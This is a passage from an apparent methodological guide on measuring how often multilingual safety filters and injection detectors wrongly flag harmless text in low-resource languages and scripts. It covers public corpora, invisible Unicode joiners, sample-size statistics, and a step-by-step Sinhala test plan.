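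Measuring a false-positive rate requires only harmless text, but few published tests measure it. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only five systematically measured errors on harmless text. One of those five benchmarks tested filters that block any prompt to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. The Bengali result is enough to show that such a filter is unusable in Bengali, without testing it on harmful examples.

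### Public sources of harmless text

FLORES+, the set of parallel translations from the watermarking study, is the most convenient source for comparing languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) discusses several alternatives and adds its own collection of web text, in which native speakers marked the lines written in their language.

| Source | Coverage | Kind of text |
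|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Over 200 language varieties, usually 2,009 sentences each | Professional translations of English news, travel and children's pages |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Hundreds of languages, about 90 lines each | Legal |
| Bible translations | Over 1,000 languages | Religious |
| Wikipedia | Over 300 languages, with very uneven amounts of text | Encyclopedic |
| CommonLID | 109 language varieties, 78 of them with at least 100 lines | Web pages |

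*Fleurs-SLU* (2025) explains that three well-known test sets, FLEURS, SIB-200 and Belebele, all build on FLORES sentences, so a filter that passes all of them has mostly passed the same text several times. Belebele also adds 900 reading questions, which professionals translated from English into 121 languages. These questions are closer to chatbot prompts than news sentences are.

Some harmless sentences are about grim subjects. FLORES covers politics and crime as well as travel and science, according to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), and the Universal Declaration mentions slavery and torture. Flagging a sentence about a murder trial is a boundary false positive, while flagging one about a beach is a baseline false positive. The developer should read an English version of each flagged sentence before deciding what went wrong.

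A collection may also use a different variety of the language from the one the product's users write. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation* (2026) found that FLORES+ had related varieties of two languages spoken in Mozambique but not the Mozambican ones, and added the missing varieties. Similarly, a filter that passes every sentence in Modern Standard Arabic may still misclassify Palestinian Arabic.

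None of these sources looks much like the text that filters usually inspect. Chat prompts contain questions, commands, typing errors and romanised words. Résumés are full of names, dates and foreign product names, and code comments mix prose with symbols. FLORES+ contains few commands, so a low FPR on it is little evidence of how an injection detector would treat a recipe or a set of instructions. A speaker of the language could write 20 ordinary openings, such as "Please summarise this paragraph", and the developer could place them before the sentences. This takes little work, but it adds only 20 different commands.

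Web text is more varied, but a developer can't assume that it is harmless. A speaker has to check it, but only needs to read the lines that the filter flags. If the filter flags 30 of 3,000 lines and the speaker judges 21 of them harmless, the FPR is about 21 in 3,000, or 0.7%. Some unflagged lines may be harmful too, but even 30 of them would barely change the result.

CommonLID leaves out some of the web text most useful for validating a false-positive rate. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues chose pages with language-identification software, then removed lines of fewer than ten characters and most lines that another program classified as English. Short greetings and sentences with a lot of English mixed in are therefore probably rarer in CommonLID than on the open web.

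A filter's developers may also have trained it on public text, which would make its FPR on that text lower than its FPR on new text. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data and refreshing them regularly. When testing another company's filter, the safest course is to include some sentences that have never been online.

### Has cleaning removed the invisible characters?

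An invisible-character check would produce no false positives on Persian text that had already lost its ZWNJs, so the test text must still contain them. FLORES+ is a good choice because Nemecek and colleagues found ZWNJs in its Persian sentences and ZWSPs in its Khmer ones. They didn't include Sinhala, so a developer should count the joiners in the Sinhala sentences before relying on them.

A developer can quickly check any collection for deleted joiners by looking at words that need them. In Sinhala, the developer can count ශ්‍රී ("Sri"), which contains a ZWJ, and ශ්රී, the misspelling without one. If the misspelling appears a thousand times and the correct form never does, some program has almost certainly deleted the ZWJs. The test is less reliable in Persian, because people often omit ZWNJ in casual writing. But news articles that contain میخواهم and never می‌خواهم ("I want") have probably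 had their ZWNJs deleted too.

The developer's own tools can also delete the joiners, for example when someone copies a test sentence from a web page into a spreadsheet. To check for this, the developer can send one known word from the stored file to the filter and compare its code points at both ends. If the collection is damaged, a speaker of the language can restore the joiners in a few hundred sentences.

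### How many texts are enough?

If a filter's true FPR is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| Harmless texts, none flagged | Example | FPR could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amharic pages in the BrowseSafe++ test | 95% |
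| 13 | Bengali pages in the BrowseSafe++ test | 21% |
| 90 | Lines of the Universal Declaration | 3.3% |
| 1,012 | The part of FLORES+ used in the watermarking study | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | A larger collection | 0.1% |

The web pages are clean copies that Chen and colleagues made of pages containing injections. A detector could correctly allow all 13 Bengali copies and still wrongly block one in five Bengali pages overall.

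When a filter does flag some texts, a Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With *f* as the share flagged and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between these two values:

[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Ten flags in 1,000 texts give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. With no flags, the interval's upper limit is slightly higher than the simple bound above, because the interval allows for error in both directions. Tuzhykov found no false positives among about 40 harmless Ukrainian messages in Latin letters, but the interval still reached 8.6%. That sample is far too small to show whether the software wrongly flags Ukrainian less often in Latin script than in Cyrillic, where the rate was 4.3%.

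Comparing two languages takes more text than checking one. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each language needs about this many texts:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 sentences, slightly more than FLORES+ contains. A developer can instead compare the filter's verdicts on each sentence and its translation, and count only the pairs where they differ. This can take fewer sentences when the same ones tend to trigger the filter in both languages. Tuzhykov used this method on 238 English messages, some harmful and some harmless, and their Ukrainian translations. The software judged four messages correctly only in English and seven only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

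### Why 1,000 sentences can be worth fewer than 300

These formulas assume that each text is independent evidence. *FLORES-200* (2022) states that its 3,001 sentences come from 842 web articles, or about 3.6 per article. If an article is about a politician whose surname resembles an insult, the filter may flag every sentence that mentions the name. Those flags have one cause, but the formulas count them as separate mistakes. The same applies when the filter passes several similar sentences.

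A common correction estimates the number of independent texts that would carry the same information:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *m* is the average number of sentences per article, and *r* measures how similar the verdicts within an article are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 3.6 sentences per article, 1,012 sentences count as 1,012 independent texts if *r* is 0, about 570 if it is 0.3, and about 280 if it is 1. If the filter flags none of the sentences, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.3%, 0.5% and 1.1%, respectively.

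Sentences from the same article are not independent, so a cautious developer can use one sentence per article or count articles instead of sentences. The same problem occurs with messages from one person, product reviews built from one template, and all 90 lines of the Universal Declaration. The HateCheck tests had about 140 sentences of implicit hate in each language, built from only about 20 templates. Sabadin and colleagues found that this made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent sentences.

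### Why some language always comes last

Suppose a filter has a true false-positive rate of 1% in each of 40 languages, and a developer tests 1,000 independent texts per language. By chance alone, the measured rates will typically range from about 0.4% in the best language to 1.7% in the worst. The developer could then conclude that the filter needs repair for the worst language, even though its true rate is the same in all 40.

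The measured gap between the best and worst languages grows with the number of languages and shrinks slowly with the number of texts. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages that each had a true error rate of 10% showed an average gap of 9.2 points with 100 texts each, and 4.6 points with 400. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. When the true gap was zero, its 95% intervals never included zero, because the best and worst of several noisy results almost always differ. When the true gap was 10 points, the intervals included it only 64–76% of the time.

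Their protocol therefore asks developers to report the following for both false positives and missed harm, at a stated threshold:

- The error rate in each language, with the number of texts and a Wilson interval.
- The gap between the best and worst languages.
- The gap that chance alone would produce, how far the observed gap exceeds it, and a p-value.
- The error rate in the worst language, with its interval.

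The developer can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling the verdicts between languages. For example, a filter might flag 8 of 1,000 texts in Hindi, 12 in Tamil and 19 in Thai, a gap of 1.1 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. The developer pools the 39 flags and 2,961 passes, assigns them at random to three groups of 1,000, and records the new gap. After several thousand shuffles, the average gap is about 0.6 points, and roughly one shuffle in ten produces a gap of 1.1 points or more. This result is a reason to collect more Thai text, but it isn't good evidence that the filter treats Thai worse. If several texts share an article, author or template, the developer should shuffle their verdicts as a block.

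The same step explains why the 12.3-point gap between PolyGuard's false-positive rates in the HateCheck tests means little, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6 points.

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 texts per language are enough to detect that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%, and about 800 if its rate is 15%. Detecting smaller differences between low rates takes the thousands of texts calculated above. These numbers apply to each comparison, so a developer who wants separate results for romanised and Devanagari Hindi needs a full set of texts in each script.

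The wider protocol also requires test sentences written by native speakers, texts that mix languages and scripts, and a statement of who labelled the data and how they settled disagreements. Public translations meet few of these requirements. They are suitable for a first check, but a company shouldn't use them alone to claim that it treats two language communities equally.

### Tests that need no corpus

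A native speaker can find many of a filter's faults in an afternoon by compiling a list of test words. The list should include words that need an invisible character, common personal and street names, greetings, religious phrases, and harmless words that resemble an insult or a command. The developer runs each word through the filter, first alone and then in a few ordinary sentences. A single failure proves that a fixed rule is wrong for that word. The list can also reveal faults in a learned classifier, but it can't give the classifier's false-positive rate, because the speaker deliberately chose difficult words.

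Besides Serbian, a developer can use eight languages for which FLORES-200 includes the same text in two scripts. *LingBench++* (2025) lists them as Acehnese, Banjar, Central Kanuri, Kashmiri, Mandarin, Minangkabau, Standard Arabic and Tamasheq. Kashmiri appears in Arabic script and Devanagari. Standard Arabic appears in Arabic and Latin letters, so a developer could run the missing Arabic comparison without writing any new text. The Latin version of the Arabic text probably won't resemble the improvised spellings people use in chat.

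Only sentences with different verdicts in the two scripts matter for this comparison. Suppose a filter flags 12 sentences only in Cyrillic and 2 only in Latin. Fourteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 1.3% of the time, so the script probably affects the verdict. Sentences that the filter flags in both scripts may still be false positives, but they don't help to compare the scripts.

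Zero-width spaces are optional in Khmer, so if a filter passes a sentence with them but flags it without them, or the reverse, it has made a mistake, whatever the sentence means. The developer can find these mistakes without labels by comparing the filter's decisions on the two versions. In Persian, the developer can take casual sentences that the filter passes, add the zero-width non-joiners that standard spelling requires, and check whether the filter still passes them.

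Zero-width non-joiners (ZWNJs) have to go where a careful writer would put them. A program that inserts them at random would break up Persian words, and a filter would have good reason to flag the result. Even the zero-width space (ZWSP), which normally leaves Arabic letters joined, separated them in one combination of fonts and layout software that Nemecek and colleagues tested.

Comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing verdicts. If adding ZWNJ raises a classifier's score from 0.30 to 0.42 on most sentences, no verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5, but a similar increase could push sentences that already score 0.45 over the threshold. The developer should also compare the filter's output text with its input, because a filter that deletes every ZWNJ and returns "safe" would otherwise pass the test.

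### Trial runs on real traffic

Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic. A company can do this before it launches a filter by letting the filter record its verdicts without blocking or changing anything. The messages are real, and no writer suffers from the mistakes. Because nearly all messages are harmless, the FPR is approximately:

FPR ≈ (flagged messages ÷ all messages) × share of reviewed flags that are wrong

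Suppose the filter flags 2,400 of 200,000 Persian messages. A Persian speaker reads 200 of the flagged ones, chosen at random, and finds 170 harmless. The FPR is about 1.2% × 85%, or 1.0%, and the review sample gives an interval of 0.95–1.07%. The estimate is precise after only 200 readings because the software has counted the flags in all 200,000 messages. If a few people wrote many of those messages, the true uncertainty is larger.

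The new filter doesn't block anything during the trial, so a company should keep its existing protections on. Collecting enough messages may also be slow. A product that gets 50 Sinhala messages a day needs two months to collect 3,000, and the sample will miss people who stopped using the product because it kept refusing their Sinhala.

Reviewers also have to read private messages, and flagged ones may concern illness, abuse or politics. In a small language community, the reviewer may even know the writer. The company can ask for consent, remove names, limit how long it keeps the text, and delete unflagged messages after counting them. Using a language model to rewrite messages for privacy is riskier, because the model may correct the unusual spelling that triggered the filter.

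An invisible-character check requires much less information. The company needs to record only the invisible character and the visible characters on either side of it, such as ZWNJ between ی and خ. A Persian speaker can usually tell which of these combinations are normal from a list, without reading anyone's message.

### What appeals can add

Successful appeals are a good source of new test cases, because each one is a mistake that mattered enough for someone to complain. But they are a poor measure of the false-positive rate unless the company also reviews flags that nobody appealed.

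For example, a filter might remove 2,000 posts in a language, and users might appeal 100 of the removals and win 60. If reviewers then check a random 200 of the other 1,900 removals and find that 60 were wrong, about 570 of the 1,900 were mistakes. The total would be about 630, more than ten times the 60 found through appeals. The company would still need the number of harmless posts in that language to calculate the FPR.

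Appealing can also reduce the writer's privacy, since a moderator has to read the post and perhaps the conversation around it. People with the most sensitive messages may prefer not to appeal.

### Paying local reviewers

A team with little traffic can pay people to write and judge messages. Mustafa and Wu report that professionals received $19–54 an hour to adapt the text of RTP-LX, a toxicity test set in 28 languages. If a person can write 40 short messages an hour, writing 1,000 would cost roughly $500–1,350 at those rates. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 test items for another project, so a set large enough to show an FPR below 0.1% is feasible for a single language. Covering many languages is harder. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions.

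Local writers may not represent everyone who uses their language. AraSafe is a set of prompts by 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two thirds of the speakers came from one country. A developer can set quotas for writers by region and age, and ask for dialect, romanised text and sentences with English words as well as formal writing.

Machine translation with human correction is cheaper but needs careful checking. One project that Mustafa and Wu reviewed reduced its Bengali translation error rate from 71% to 12% by having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them. Even at 12%, someone who speaks the language should read every flagged translation before anyone counts it as a false positive.

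Reviewers also disagree about what is harmless. Sabadin and colleagues report that native speakers labelled as hateful 55% of the French sentences that the HateCheck tests class as harmless. An FPR based on such sentences partly measures disagreement between people. Everyday messages should cause fewer disputes, and a second reviewer can judge the flagged ones independently. If the two reviewers disagree, the company can publish the FPR with and without the disputed messages.

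### A minimum test plan for one script

Sinhala is a good example because its script is used mainly for one language and its ordinary spelling needs the zero-width joiner. A team that wants to show its filter's false-positive rate in Sinhala is below 1% should write down that limit and the filter's threshold before seeing any results.

1. **Check the route.** Send ශ්‍රී ලංකා ("Sri Lanka") from the stored file through the filter to the chatbot. The code points should be identical at the end.
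2. **Run a word list.** Ask two speakers for 100 words and names each, including many with ZWJ. Fix every fault in a fixed rule, and keep the list for later versions.
3. **Run FLORES+ in Sinhala and English.** Confirm that the Sinhala sentences contain ZWJs, then run all 2,009 in both languages. If the filter flags no Sinhala sentences, the upper bound is about 0.15% if they are independent and 0.5% if each article counts only once.
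4. **Remove the joiners from a copy.** Run the Sinhala sentences again without their ZWJs. If the correctly spelled versions score higher or receive more flags, the filter is penalising correct spelling.
5. **Collect 1,000 everyday messages.** Ask 100 speakers to write ten each, in the style they would use with a chatbot. If the messages are independent, the top of the Wilson interval stays below 1% with up to three false positives, but not with four. Collect romanised Sinhala separately, because it needs its own result.
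6. **Add 50 harmful messages.** Have a speaker write or check them. They are too few for a precise FNR, but enough to expose a filter that passes nearly everything.
7. **Run the filter without blocking.** Continue until it has seen at least 3,000 Sinhala messages, then have a speaker review the flagged ones, or a random 200 if there are more. If the estimated FPR is above 1%, the filter isn't ready, even if it passed every earlier step.
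8. **Publish the counts and repeat the test.** Give the number of texts, flags and writers with each rate. Run steps 1 to 6 again whenever the filter, its threshold or its Unicode data changes.
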